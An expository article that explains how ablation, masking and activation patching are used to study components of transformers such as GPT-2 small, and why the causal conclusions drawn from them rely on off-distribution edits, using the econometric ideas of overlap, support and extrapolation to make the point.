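# Ablation and masking experiments in neural networks: off-distribution edits and the limits of causal claims

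## What ablation and masking experiments do, and what is inferred from them

Ablation is a way to find out what the parts of a trained neural network do. A researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the numbers that one part computes, lets the run finish, and compares the output with that of an unmodified run. Masking applies the same idea to the input. The researcher blanks out some pixels, words or table columns and records how the prediction changes. If performance drops, researchers usually conclude that the part or feature contributed to the task, and they take the size of the drop as a measure of its contribution.

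Ablation descends from lesion studies in neuroscience. In those studies, if damaging a brain region impairs a behaviour, that counts as evidence that the region helps to produce it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe ablation as the counterpart of such studies. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) explicitly borrowed this approach, damaging two vision networks to see how they organise what they have learned.

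Machine-learning papers also use "ablation study" for experiments that leave out a new module to show that it improves performance. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes this use, which justifies a design choice after the fact, from disabling components to learn how a network works internally.

### How a transformer turns text into scores

Many of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector that encodes its identity and position. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every later part of the network reads from and adds to.

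GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions: it assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, which is what "attending" to a token means, and writes a transformed mixture of what it reads there into the stream at the current position. An MLP works on each position separately and passes the vector through a layer of nonlinear units, the neurons. If x_i is the stream on entering attention layer i, and h_{i,j} is head j of that layer, then the stream on leaving it is

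x_i + Σ_j h_{i,j}(x_i),

and the MLP adds its own output in the same way. The label "head 9.6" means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector at the final position, and a matrix converts it into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, that token is e^d times as probable.

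This additive design makes ablation look natural, since each head adds a separate term to a sum and software can replace one term without changing the others. The effect on the output is not additive in the same way, because later heads and MLPs take the altered sum as input and respond to it nonlinearly.

### The indirect object task and its circuit

The field's most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In its task, indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small is given an unfinished sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that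 of the repeated name. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

The tutorial *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, a software library that many of these experiments use, shows the scores for one such sentence. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 (a probability of about 70%) and "John" gets 15.35 (about 4.5%), a difference of 2.74. Taking the difference cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the model's evidence that the next word is a name.

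Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of components said to carry out the task. The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

| Class of head | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
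| Duplicate Token Heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has already occurred |
| Induction Heads | Produce the same signal by way of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Steer the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Attend to "Mary" from the final position and copy the name to the output |
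| Negative Name Mover Heads (10.7, 11.10) | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup Name Mover Heads (eight heads) | Take over the copying when researchers knock out the Name Mover Heads |

### The operation, from clean run to measured drop

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write an ablated run as

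M(x | do(a = ã)).

M is the model, x the input, a an activation inside the model, and ã the value that replaces it. The notation do(a = ã) comes from causal inference and means that a is set to ã instead of being computed from earlier steps. The network then runs every later step with ã in place of a.

In ablation, ã is meant to carry no information about the current input. Researchers use zero, an average over many inputs, a value from some other input, or an optimised constant. In activation patching, ã is the value the same component had on a chosen second input x′, usually a "corrupted" copy of the "clean" prompt with, say, different names in the same sentence. Researchers can paste corrupted activations into a clean run to see what behaviour is lost, or clean activations into a corrupted run to see what is restored. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give "interchange intervention", "causal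 tracing" and "resample ablation" as other names for patching, so the same experiment can be called ablation in one paper and patching in another. In masking, the researcher performs the same operation on the input, replacing part of x itself.

Suppose a researcher wants to ablate Name Mover Head 9.9 on the sentence about Mary and John. The clean run comes first and yields a logit difference. Next the researcher needs a replacement value. Wang and colleagues averaged a head's output over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. Such an average keeps what all these sentences share, for instance that the head is outputting a name, and loses which name it is. In the second run everything before head 9.9 proceeds as before. The software then inserts the average in place of the head's output, and the rest of the network computes new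 logits from the altered stream. The measured effect is

Δ = (clean logit difference) − (ablated logit difference),

averaged over many sentences. A positive Δ means that performance fell.

The same procedure can test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. When Wang and colleagues did this, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the 26 heads in their circuit kept 87% of it.

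In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn on a simpler task, in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. The score was the log-probability of the correct word. Huang picked the five heads whose removal lowered the score most on half of the examples and re-tested them on the other half. There, zeroing them lowered the score by 0.412 nats (natural-log units) on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five.

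Huang's study also found a mistake in existing code for ablating individual heads. GPT-2 mixes its twelve heads through one matrix before their output reaches the residual stream. The code zeroed a slice of the output after this step, which disturbed a blend of all twelve heads. Its per-head results had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two versions shared none of their top five heads. Interpreting Δ therefore requires checking that the a in the formula is the component named in the claim.

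### The inference in three premises

Researchers rarely stop at Δ. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes the usual claim: that a component, path or circuit causally supports a behaviour of the original network. The measurement, however, comes from an edited network. Getting from one to the other takes an argument, which papers seldom write out:

- Premise 1: the replacement removes the component's information about the input and adds none.
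- Premise 2: the rest of the network processes the edited state as it processes natural ones.
- Premise 3: an effect measured with everything else in place still holds when other components change.
- Conclusion: the change in output is what the component contributes in normal operation.

Δ exactly measures what happens when software writes ã into a. As Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and manipulate the inside of a network with perfect precision, which no one can do with a brain or an economy. But drawing a conclusion about the unedited model from Δ requires the premises.

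Most of the risk lies in the assumption about how the rest of the network responds, because an edit can create a combination of activations that no real input produces. Inferring normal behaviour from the result is then extrapolation in the econometric sense. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note that intervention studies assume the edited states are realistic, often without testing this. They compared natural and edited states for three popular methods and found a measurable shift in each. They also stress that a shift need not be harmful, because some shifts don't affect anything the network computes afterwards, and whether the others matter depends on the claim.

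### What depends on the conclusion

Circuit discovery depends most directly on interpreting Δ correctly. Automated methods such as ACDC work backwards through the network, ablating each connection in turn and discarding those whose removal changes the output little, so misinterpreting Δ leads to errors in the published circuit diagram.

Attribution, which ranks components by importance, relies on the same inference. For example, *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) replaces each attention head and MLP block with its average activation, ranks them by the resulting loss in creativity scores, and calls the top ten "creativity-critical". It then repeats the ablations on factual questions and compares the results with those for 200 randomly sampled components. The random sample helps distinguish effects specific to the ten from the effects of ablating any component,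 but it can't establish that the drop in creativity measures what the ten do in an intact model.

Researchers also rely on the conclusion when they check learned features. Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They find these features without any intervention. Grant and colleagues observe that researchers then often use causal edits as the final test of whether the features are meaningful.

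Pruning, the removal of components to make a model smaller, doesn't depend on these premises. An engineer who deletes a head only needs to know whether the smaller model still works. The premises matter if someone then claims that the deleted head was idle. Huang, citing earlier work on pruning attention heads, warns against that inference because a head can be dispensable and still have been doing something specific to the task.

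### How each premise can fail

Replacing a value with zero can do more than remove information about the input. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. The only information the program uses from one connection to an attention head is the token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another input therefore does not change the output, but zeroing it destroys the position codes and makes the connection look essential.

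Zeroing a component of a trained model can greatly overstate the damage from losing the information it carries. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces each attention head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero. Neither value carries information about the sentence, so nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing such a component must come from the choice of zero.

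The premise about normal processing failed in the original IOI study. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, the Backup Name Movers, now supplied the correct name. In unedited runs, the Name Movers have the largest positive direct effect on the answer, so the 5% drop understates their importance. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes the general point that measured importance can reflect a network's self-repair as much as the component's role.

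In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually weakened the signal of two Name Movers instead of deleting it. As the signal fell, seven of the ten later heads that the edit could reach raised their contributions roughly linearly. This suggests a fixed coupling already at work in the clean model, rather than a backup mechanism that switches on only after ablation. If that is right, the rest of the network was responding as it normally does, at least for edits within the natural range, and Wang and colleagues' result is a weaker counterexample to the premise than it appeared. The 5% would still be the wrong figure for the Name Movers' contribution, because it combines the loss of their signal with the other heads' response to that loss.

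The premise about other components fails when parts can stand in for one another. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does, a logical OR. Removing either circuit alone has no effect, so ablating them one at a time gives each a score of zero, but removing both destroys the behaviour. They found something similar in their initial tests on GPT-2 small. The model still did the IOI task well after they knocked out any single MLP other than the first, but it could not do the task after they knocked out all eleven of the later MLPs together.

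*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses this problem with a stricter test. The method splits a model's weights into small learned components and gives each a causal importance between 0 and 1 on every input. Any subset that contains the important components should then reproduce the model's output. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method samples them by setting each component to a random strength between its importance and 1. A component with an importance of 0 can be removed, left intact or set anywhere in between, and the output should stay the same in every case. Deleting all the supposedly unimportant components at once would test only one of these combinations.

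## Support, overlap and extrapolation in econometrics

"Extrapolation" is a term from econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates causes and effects from data. Here it describes drawing conclusions about an unedited network from an edited one. Economists can rarely set a variable themselves, so they compare people, firms or countries that happen to differ, and the data may not contain the comparison they want.

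### Potential outcomes and identification

Take a job-training programme. Every worker has two potential outcomes: Y1, what the worker would earn after the training, and Y0, what the same worker would earn without it. Let D be 1 for workers who attend and 0 for the others. A survey then records

Y = D·Y1 + (1 − D)·Y0.

The effect on one worker is Y1 − Y0, and nobody observes both terms. Economists therefore study averages, such as the average effect on everyone, E(Y1 − Y0), or the average effect on participants, E(Y1 − Y0 | D = 1). The specific quantity that a study is designed to estimate is called its estimand.

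Suppose the programme admits only workers with a driving licence, and a lottery among licence holders decides who attends. Six invented workers report these weekly earnings in dollars:

| Worker | Licence | Attended | Y0 | Y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | ? | 620 |
| Ben | yes | yes | ? | 580 |
| Carla | yes | no | 540 | ? |
| Dev | yes | no | 500 | ? |
| Eva | no | no | 450 | ? |
| Finn | no | no | 430 | ? |

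Because of the lottery, we can use Carla and Dev's earnings to estimate what Ana and Ben would have earned without training. The estimated effect for licence holders is 600 − 520 = $80 a week. With two people in each group, the estimate is very noisy, but a larger survey would make it more precise.

Even a survey of a million people like Eva and Finn would leave their Y1 column empty. They average $440 without training, and an average Y1 of $440, $520 or $280 would fit the table equally well. The average effect on all six workers would then be $53, $80 or zero, respectively.

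Economists say that data identify an estimand if the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Estimation is the separate task of approximating that value from a finite sample. Here the data identify the effect on licence holders but not the effect on everyone.

Standard software does not warn about this. A regression of earnings on attendance and licence would give a single effect, $80, and a reader could easily apply it to Eva and Finn. For them, the figure depends entirely on the equation's assumption that training adds the same amount with or without a licence.

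### Structural gaps and chance gaps

The condition that fails for Eva and Finn is overlap, which epidemiologists call positivity. Let X stand for the characteristics that a study takes into account. Overlap requires

0 < P(D = 1 | X = x) < 1

for every x that occurs in the population. The probability in the middle is the propensity score. The support of X among participants is the set of values that participants can have, and the common support is the set that both participants and non-participants can have.

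Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, show where the condition enters the argument. If attendance is as good as random among people with the same X, then

E(Y1) = Σ_x E(Y | D = 1, X = x) · Pr(X = x),

and everything on the right is observable. But if nobody with some value x′ ever attends, E(Y | D = 1, X = x′) is an average over no one and the formula breaks down. The average effect on participants needs only half of the condition: for each kind of participant there must be some comparable non-participants. Workers without a licence then drop out of the problem.

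A gap in overlap is structural if people of some kind cannot receive the treatment, or cannot avoid it. Zivich and colleagues give the example of penicillin for patients with a known penicillin allergy, who receive it only by mistake. A gap can also arise by chance, when the population includes both treated and untreated people of some kind but the sample happens to include only one of the two groups.

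A researcher can't tell from the sample alone which kind of gap it has. In an example from the same paper, two yes-or-no traits divide 246 people into four groups, and all 15 members of one group took the treatment. The sample could have come from a population where people in that group can never go untreated, or from one where 1% of them do. At 1%, a group of 15 would contain no untreated person 86% of the time, so the researcher would hardly be "unlucky", as the paper puts it. Telling the two populations apart requires outside knowledge about how people come to be treated.

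Collecting more data can close a gap that arose by chance, but no finite sample is guaranteed to do so, and some gaps always remain when a characteristic is continuous, such as exact age. The usual alternative is to fill the gap with a statistical model based on neighbouring groups. For instance, the model could assume that the two traits contribute separately to the log-odds of treatment. Fitted to the three groups that contain both treated and untreated people, it would predict that about 7% of the fourth go untreated. That estimate would be poor in the population where the true figure is 1%, and the error would be hard to detect from the sample.

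More flexible methods still need such assumptions. When Zivich and colleagues used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, the result depended on the minimum group size allowed in each tree. With a minimum of ten people, the estimates were close to the simple model's. With a minimum of five, the forest could estimate a probability of zero for the empty cell, which led to division by zero in the next step.

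### How far a question lies from the data

Overlap is a yes-or-no condition on a population, but researchers also want to know how far they can trust an answer that goes a little beyond their data. King and Zeng (2006) took up this question for political science in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*. They focus on model dependence, which is how much an answer changes when a researcher swaps one well-fitting model for another.

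A fitted equation produces a number for any input. King and Zeng point out that if a linear model implies that one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income, it also implies that 50 more years add $50,000. Somewhere between one year and 50, the answer comes to depend on the assumption of a straight line rather than on the data.

An invented example shows how this happens. A survey records average weekly earnings after zero to four weeks of training. Two possible models of earnings after x weeks are a line, 400 + 40x, and a curve, 400 + 48x − 2x².

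| Weeks of training (x) | Survey | Line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 443 | 440 | 446 |
| 2 | 484 | 480 | 488 |
| 3 | 523 | 520 | 526 |
| 4 | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| 6 | none | 640 | 616 |
| 12 | none | 880 | 688 |
| 20 | none | 1,200 | 560 |

Within the survey, the line and the curve miss the recorded figures by exactly the same amounts, never more than $4, so no test of fit can distinguish them. Their predictions differ by $24 at six weeks and by $640 at twenty weeks. The line predicts that twenty weeks of training more than double a worker's pay, while the curve predicts no larger an increase than from four weeks.

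The usual confidence interval measures only the uncertainty that remains if the model is correct, so it doesn't show how much an extrapolation depends on the choice of model. King and Zeng illustrate this with a line and a quadratic that are indistinguishable within the range of the data. Farther from the data, the quadratic lies outside the line's confidence interval.

King and Zeng also proved a general result. Take two models g1 and g2 that give nearly the same answer at some central point X* of the data. Assume that neither can change faster than a fixed rate, L1 for g1 and L2 for g2. On the way from X* to a distant point x, g1 can then move by at most L1 times the distance and g2 by at most L2 times the distance. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so

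‖g1(x) − g2(x)‖ ≤ (L1 + L2)·‖x − X*‖ + ‖g1(X*) − g2(X*)‖.

The last term is close to zero by assumption, so the limit grows in proportion to distance. The actual disagreement can be smaller than the limit. In the training example, starting from two weeks, the limit at twenty weeks is $1,592 and the actual disagreement is $640. Another pair of models might agree perfectly at twenty weeks. The theorem shows that model dependence can be greater at larger distances, but it doesn't establish that any particular distant prediction is wrong.

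King and Zeng apply this idea to many variables at once by using the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the data points. For one variable, it runs from the lowest observed value to the highest. For two, it is the polygon that a rubber band would form around the plotted points. Answering a question about a point inside the hull is interpolation, and answering one about a point outside it is extrapolation.

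The convex hull accounts for combinations of values, which separate checks on each variable would miss. In a survey of workers aged 20 to 60 with up to 40 years of experience, a 25-year-old with 30 years of experience is within the range of both variables but far outside the hull.

Computing the hull itself is impractical with more than a few variables. King and Zeng instead check whether the point in question is a weighted average of the observed cases, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. If it is, the point is inside the hull. Standard linear-programming software can do this check in seconds. The check needs no outcome data, so researchers can run it before they collect any.

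A point can lie inside the hull and still be far from every observation, for example in the middle of a ring of data. King and Zeng therefore also measure the distance from the point to each observation. They divide the gap on each variable by that variable's range, then average over the variables. They suggest counting the observations within a set distance of the point, roughly the average distance between pairs of observations.

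They applied both checks to a common question in political science, how democracy affects a country. Their data covered 5,814 country-years, each one country in one year. They constructed a hypothetical case from each full democracy by making it an autocracy, and from each autocracy by making it a full democracy, with everything else unchanged. Only 28.4% of these cases fell within the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, because the data contain autocracies that resemble Poland in other respects, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside. For autocracies changed to full democracies, an average of 2.4% of the data lay within a distance of 0.1 of the hypothetical case.

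### The dispute over the hull test

King and Zeng applied these tests to a study of United Nations peacekeeping by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis, and concluded that its main counterfactuals were far from the data. In *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, a reply to critics, they describe how they then looked for a rival model by adding one term, an interaction between UN intervention and the length of the war. They report that measures of fit did not clearly favour either model, and that the two gave different answers about what the UN's presence achieved. Sambanis and Doyle disputed the claim about fit.

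Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, then criticized the tests. They simulated data designed to have no risk of extrapolation bias, and the tests still often indicated extrapolation. False warnings became more common as the number of observations fell relative to the number of variables. They concluded that the tests are too strict for many data sets in political science.

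King and Zeng reply in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009) that their critics, Sambanis and Michaelides, changed the definition of extrapolation. In the simulations, treated and untreated cases came from the same population, so every kind of case could in principle appear in either group. Sambanis and Michaelides counted a counterfactual question as safe if it fell within the support of that population, whereas King and Zeng consider only the cases in the sample.

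In their example, the observations are 0, 1 and 3, so a question about 200 is plainly a huge extrapolation. But if we assume the numbers come from a Poisson distribution, which can produce any whole number from zero up, then 200 is within the population's support. If we assume a normal distribution, whose support is the entire number line, no value would count as extrapolation.

King and Zeng also reran the simulations and measured the distance from each case to its nearest counterpart in the other group. That distance grew with fewer observations or more variables, and the hull test gave more warnings under the same conditions. With ten variables, each divided into ten bins, filling every cell would take at least 10¹⁰ observations.

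The simulations and the reply are compatible. Sambanis and Michaelides showed that an estimate can be unbiased despite a warning from the hull test, which will happen whenever the assumed model also holds outside the data. King and Zeng accept that their measures may be too conservative for a researcher who knows the population and the correct functional form, but reply that almost no one working with observational data does. When a point lies outside the hull, the answer therefore depends on a model as well as the data, but it may or may not be biased. If nearly every question asked of a dataset with many variables gets a warning, the hull test no longer distinguishes mild extrapolation from extreme extrapolation, and the distance measure becomes more useful.

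### Splitting the bias of a training evaluation

It is hard to judge from simulations how much missing overlap matters in practice. Heckman, Ichimura and colleagues (1998), in *Characterizing Selection Bias Using Experimental Data*, measured this using a job-training experiment in the United States. Male applicants were randomly assigned to receive training or to a control group. The researchers compared the 508 controls with 388 men who were eligible for the programme but had not taken part. Neither group received the training, so any difference in their earnings is the bias that would result from using the non-participants as a comparison group.

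Over the six quarters after the programme, the controls earned $342 a month less than the non-participants. The experimental estimate of the effect of training was +$44 a month. A simple comparison of trainees with non-participants would therefore have made training appear to reduce the men's earnings by an average of about $298 a month.

Heckman and colleagues split the bias into three parts, B = B1 + B2 + B3. They estimated each man's probability of taking part and found the common support, the range of probabilities that occurs in both groups.

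| Part of the bias | What it captures | Dollars per month |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Men outside the common support, who have no counterparts in the other group | +218 |
| B2 | Different weighting: within the common support, the two groups are concentrated at different probabilities | −584 |
| B3 | Selection on unobservables: men with the same estimated probability still earn different amounts | +23 |
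| B | Total | −342 |

(The parts differ from the total by a dollar because of rounding.) B1 and B2 together make up nearly the whole bias, and they have opposite signs. Correcting only for missing support would have increased the size of the bias, from −342 to about −561. The two parts are also not fully separate. Each sums earnings over the men in a region without averaging them, so the share of a group that falls outside the common support affects both.

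B3, the bias from unobserved differences, is 7% of the total in absolute terms, but it covers only the participants who have counterparts. Averaged over those men alone, it was $38 a month, 87% of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. The ratio of 23 to 38 implies that about 60% of the controls fell within the common support. The $38 estimate has a standard error of $63, so the data are also compatible with no remaining bias or with several times as much.

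The same study tested estimators that a researcher without an experiment might use, including nearest-neighbour matching, which pairs each participant with the most similar non-participant. When the researchers ignored common support, the bias from matching averaged $62 but ranged from −$166 to +$221 between quarters. Restricting the matching to the common support made the estimates more stable, with a quarterly bias between $34 and $123, but did not reduce the average bias, which was $77.

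Comparing men in different labour markets biased the estimates more. The researchers matched controls from Jersey City and Providence with non-participants from Corpus Christi and Fort Wayne, using a smoother form of matching that had given an average bias of $47 in the full sample. The bias became −$216, about five times the true effect of the programme.

All of these corrections rely on an estimated propensity score, which King and Zeng consider a poor tool for finding the common support. To check an estimated score, researchers test whether people with equal scores have similar characteristics in both groups. Outside the common support this test must fail, because one group is missing there. A failed test might mean either that the score is wrong or that the groups don't overlap, and the researcher must settle one question to answer the other. King and Zeng recommend removing points outside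 the hull before estimating the score.

King and Zeng also extended the three-part split with a fourth source of error, post-treatment bias, which arises when a researcher holds constant something that the treatment changes. If democracy makes countries richer, then comparing democracies and autocracies with equal national income removes part of democracy's effect. The comparison also assumes an unusual situation, in which a country becomes democratic and its income fails to respond. They suggest studying the joint effect of a change in both variables, which is closer to what happens in the world. This changes the estimand, so it helps only if the researcher also cares about the joint effect.

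### Weak overlap

Even where overlap holds everywhere, the data may contain very little information about some groups. If one in a thousand workers of a certain kind attends a programme, the effect on these workers is identified, but an estimate from a sample of two thousand of them relies on about two attendees.

Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, distinguishes strict overlap, where propensity scores stay some fixed distance away from zero and one, from weak overlap, where they can come arbitrarily close. The difference matters because a standard estimator divides by the propensity score. Writing e(X) for the score, one can recover the average outcome under treatment as

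E(Y1) = E[D·Y / e(X)].

Inverse propensity weighting counts a treated person with a propensity score of 0.01 as a hundred people, to represent the ninety-nine similar people who went untreated as well. The estimate is right on average, but it can change sharply depending on whether a given sample includes such a person.

How badly the estimate behaves depends on how common tiny scores are. Dorn describes this with a number γ, such that the share of people with scores below π is at most proportional to π^(γ−1). Take the simplest case, in which the share is exactly π^(γ−1). The variance of the estimator depends on the average of 1/e(X), which works out as

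E[1/e(X)] = (γ − 1)/(γ − 2) for γ > 2.

At γ = 3 this average is 2, at γ = 2.1 it is 11, and at γ = 2, where scores are spread evenly between zero and one, it is infinite. Nobody has a score of exactly zero in any of these cases, so the data always identify E(Y1). But Dorn, citing 2010 work by Shakeeb Khan and Elie Tamer, explains that below 2 there may be no estimator that converges at the usual rate without stronger assumptions. The familiar interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of an estimate can then miss the true value even in very large samples.

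Applied researchers often respond by dropping people with extreme scores, which changes the population whose effect they measure. Dorn keeps the original population and combines two devices. A model μ(X) first predicts each person's outcome under treatment. The estimator then corrects the prediction using the people who received the treatment, but never divides by less than a threshold b:

μ(X) + D·(Y − μ(X)) / max{e(X), b}.

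As the sample grows, b shrinks slowly enough to control the variance but fast enough that the resulting bias becomes negligible. In simulations with very weak overlap, tests based on this estimator rejected true hypotheses somewhat too often at 1,000 and 10,000 observations, but not at 100,000.

Dorn also applied the method to hospital data on right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure, where overlap is known to be weak. The estimated harm of the procedure was 0.17 standard errors higher than under a common rule that drops people with scores within 10% of either end, and the standard error was 5.1% larger. In this case, keeping the full population reduced precision only slightly. The method still requires the outcome to vary smoothly with X, and more smoothly where overlap is weaker, because in regions with few treated people the prediction μ(X) has to rely on data from other regions.

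### Policies that no one has tried

In a 2007 survey of programme evaluation, James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil distinguish evaluating a policy that a government has already carried out from forecasting the effects of a known policy in a new environment or of a policy that no one has tried.

For a past policy, overlap can hold for some groups, and a researcher can look for them. For an untried policy, P(D = 1 | X = x) is zero for every x, so there are no treated people to compare with untreated ones. A forecast has to come from a theory that links the new policy to changes that have already occurred. For example, an economist can predict the effect of a tax that has never existed by looking at how buyers reacted to past price rises. This works if the tax isn't much larger than the price changes on record and if buyers treat a tax like any other price rise, which the price data can't confirm.

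Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, draws a similar line between attributing an effect to a cause when both have already occurred in a population, and predicting what a future intervention will do there. Khosrowi looks at methods that carry an experimental result from one population to another by adjusting for measured differences. Suppose that a given cut in class size raises test scores by

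b + g·W,

where W is the quality of the teachers. With b = 1, g = 0.5 and W = 4, scores rise by 3 points in the experiment. In a second school district with weaker teachers, W = 2, the adjusted forecast is 2 points.

This forecast assumes that g is the same in both districts. If g were −0.5 in the second, smaller classes would have no effect there. Such reversals are conceivable. Khosrowi describes extra tuition that helps pupils in one place but stigmatises them in another. To measure g in the second district by experiment, a researcher would have to change class sizes there, which would reveal the effect directly and make the original experiment redundant. Philosophers of science call this problem the extrapolator's circle.

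One proposed solution is to compare the mechanisms in the two populations only at the stages through which any effect has to pass. Khosrowi argues that this can help with attribution, such as deciding whether a mould toxin that causes cancer in animals also caused the cancers observed in people. It is much less useful for predicting the response to a new policy, because the response that would reveal the mechanism hasn't happened yet. Khosrowi suggests that economists may need qualitative evidence about how people in the target population are likely to respond, as well as the numerical data they prefer.

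## What counts as support inside a network

The terms of the job-training example also apply to an ablation. The unit is a prompt instead of a worker, and the treatment is the value a component takes. The covariates are the activations that the edit doesn't change, which are those in earlier layers and in the other components of the same layer. Later activations respond to the edit, so they are part of the outcome.

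| Term | Job-training survey | Ablation of head 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One worker | One prompt |
| Treatment | Attending the course or not | The head's own output or a replacement value |
| Covariates | The worker's licence and other traits | Activations that the edit leaves alone |
| Outcome | Weekly earnings | Logit difference |
| Support | Combinations of traits and attendance that can occur | Internal states that unedited runs can produce |
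| Overlap | Every kind of worker might or might not attend | Every setting of the other activations can occur with either value of the head |

In an unedited run, the prompt and the weights fix every activation. On a prompt x, head 9.9 therefore has only one possible value. Writing that value as a(x),

P(a = ã | x) = 1 if ã = a(x), and 0 otherwise.

Overlap fails for every prompt, as it did for Eva and Finn, who could never attend the course. The failure is structural, so running more prompts can't fix it. Other prompts give the head other values, but they also change the covariates.

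A researcher could nominally restore overlap by recording less about each prompt, such as only its template, because two sentences from the same template can produce different values in head 9.9. But those sentences also contain different names, and changing the names affects the output through many components besides that head.

The same problem arises outside neural networks. Puli, Perotte and Ranganath (2021), in *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders*, discuss studies that search the genome for variants affecting disease. Ancestry influences both a person's variants and their risk of disease, so researchers adjust for it, but they calculate ancestry from the same variants. Two people with identical variants therefore always have the same calculated ancestry. Overlap fails however many people take part, and the data can't identify the variants' effects in general without further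 assumptions.

### Two estimands

An economist in this position would have to add assumptions or change the question, but a researcher with a neural network can run the edited model. The clean run gives one potential outcome for a prompt and the edited run gives the other, so the researcher observes both, which isn't possible even in a randomised experiment.

The edit effect, Δ, is the average difference between the two runs. The researcher knows it exactly for the prompts tested. Extending it to other prompts of the same kind involves ordinary sampling error but requires no assumption about overlap.

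Most researchers also want to know the component's natural role, which is what it contributes when nobody edits the network. That role depends on how later layers use the component's output in unedited runs. An edited run is evidence about it only if later layers process the edited state by the same rules they follow in unedited runs.

Both fields extrapolate, but at different points in the argument. Eva didn't take the course, so the economist has to extrapolate to estimate what she would have earned if she had. The network researcher can observe the outcome of an ablation, but extrapolates when using it to explain how the network normally works. The same problem would arise if a government forced Eva onto the course and she had to walk three hours each way because she can't drive. Her pay afterwards would show the effect of forcing her, but it would be a poor guide to how the course works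 for the people who normally take it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should name their estimand. In their main example, a researcher replaces the activations at one layer and the model starts or stops refusing requests. The result supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, because several hypotheses about the mechanism may predict the same result. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish. In a conference talk, Grant and colleagues similarly distinguish finding "a" pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it.

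*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) names three assumptions behind using the effects of activation patching to infer the role a component normally plays: that the targeted components account for all causal pathways, that the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. It notes that Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification did not state that its circuit accounts for all causal pathways.

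### Real values in combinations that never occur

The second of these assumptions, about dormant circuits, is hardest to defend when the edited state lies outside the support. Whether it does depends on whether we mean the marginal or the joint support. A component's marginal support is the set of values it takes across natural runs. The joint support is the set of combinations of values that all the components take together in those runs.

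A value copied from another run is always in the marginal support, because the network produced it, but its combination with the other activations in the current run may be new. If a researcher pastes the output of head 9.9 from a sentence about Anna and Tom into the sentence about Mary and John, the head writes "Anna" into the residual stream while the other Name Movers write "Mary". This resembles the 25-year-old with 30 years of experience, whose age and experience are each ordinary on their own.

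Grant and colleagues prove that such combinations are hard to avoid. Imagine a layer with two activations, h₁ and h₂, whose natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Copy the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r), and the result is (r, r), at a distance of

√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

from the centre. Each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally, yet the state is well outside the disc. No swap between two points of the disc can go further, since neither coordinate can exceed r in size.

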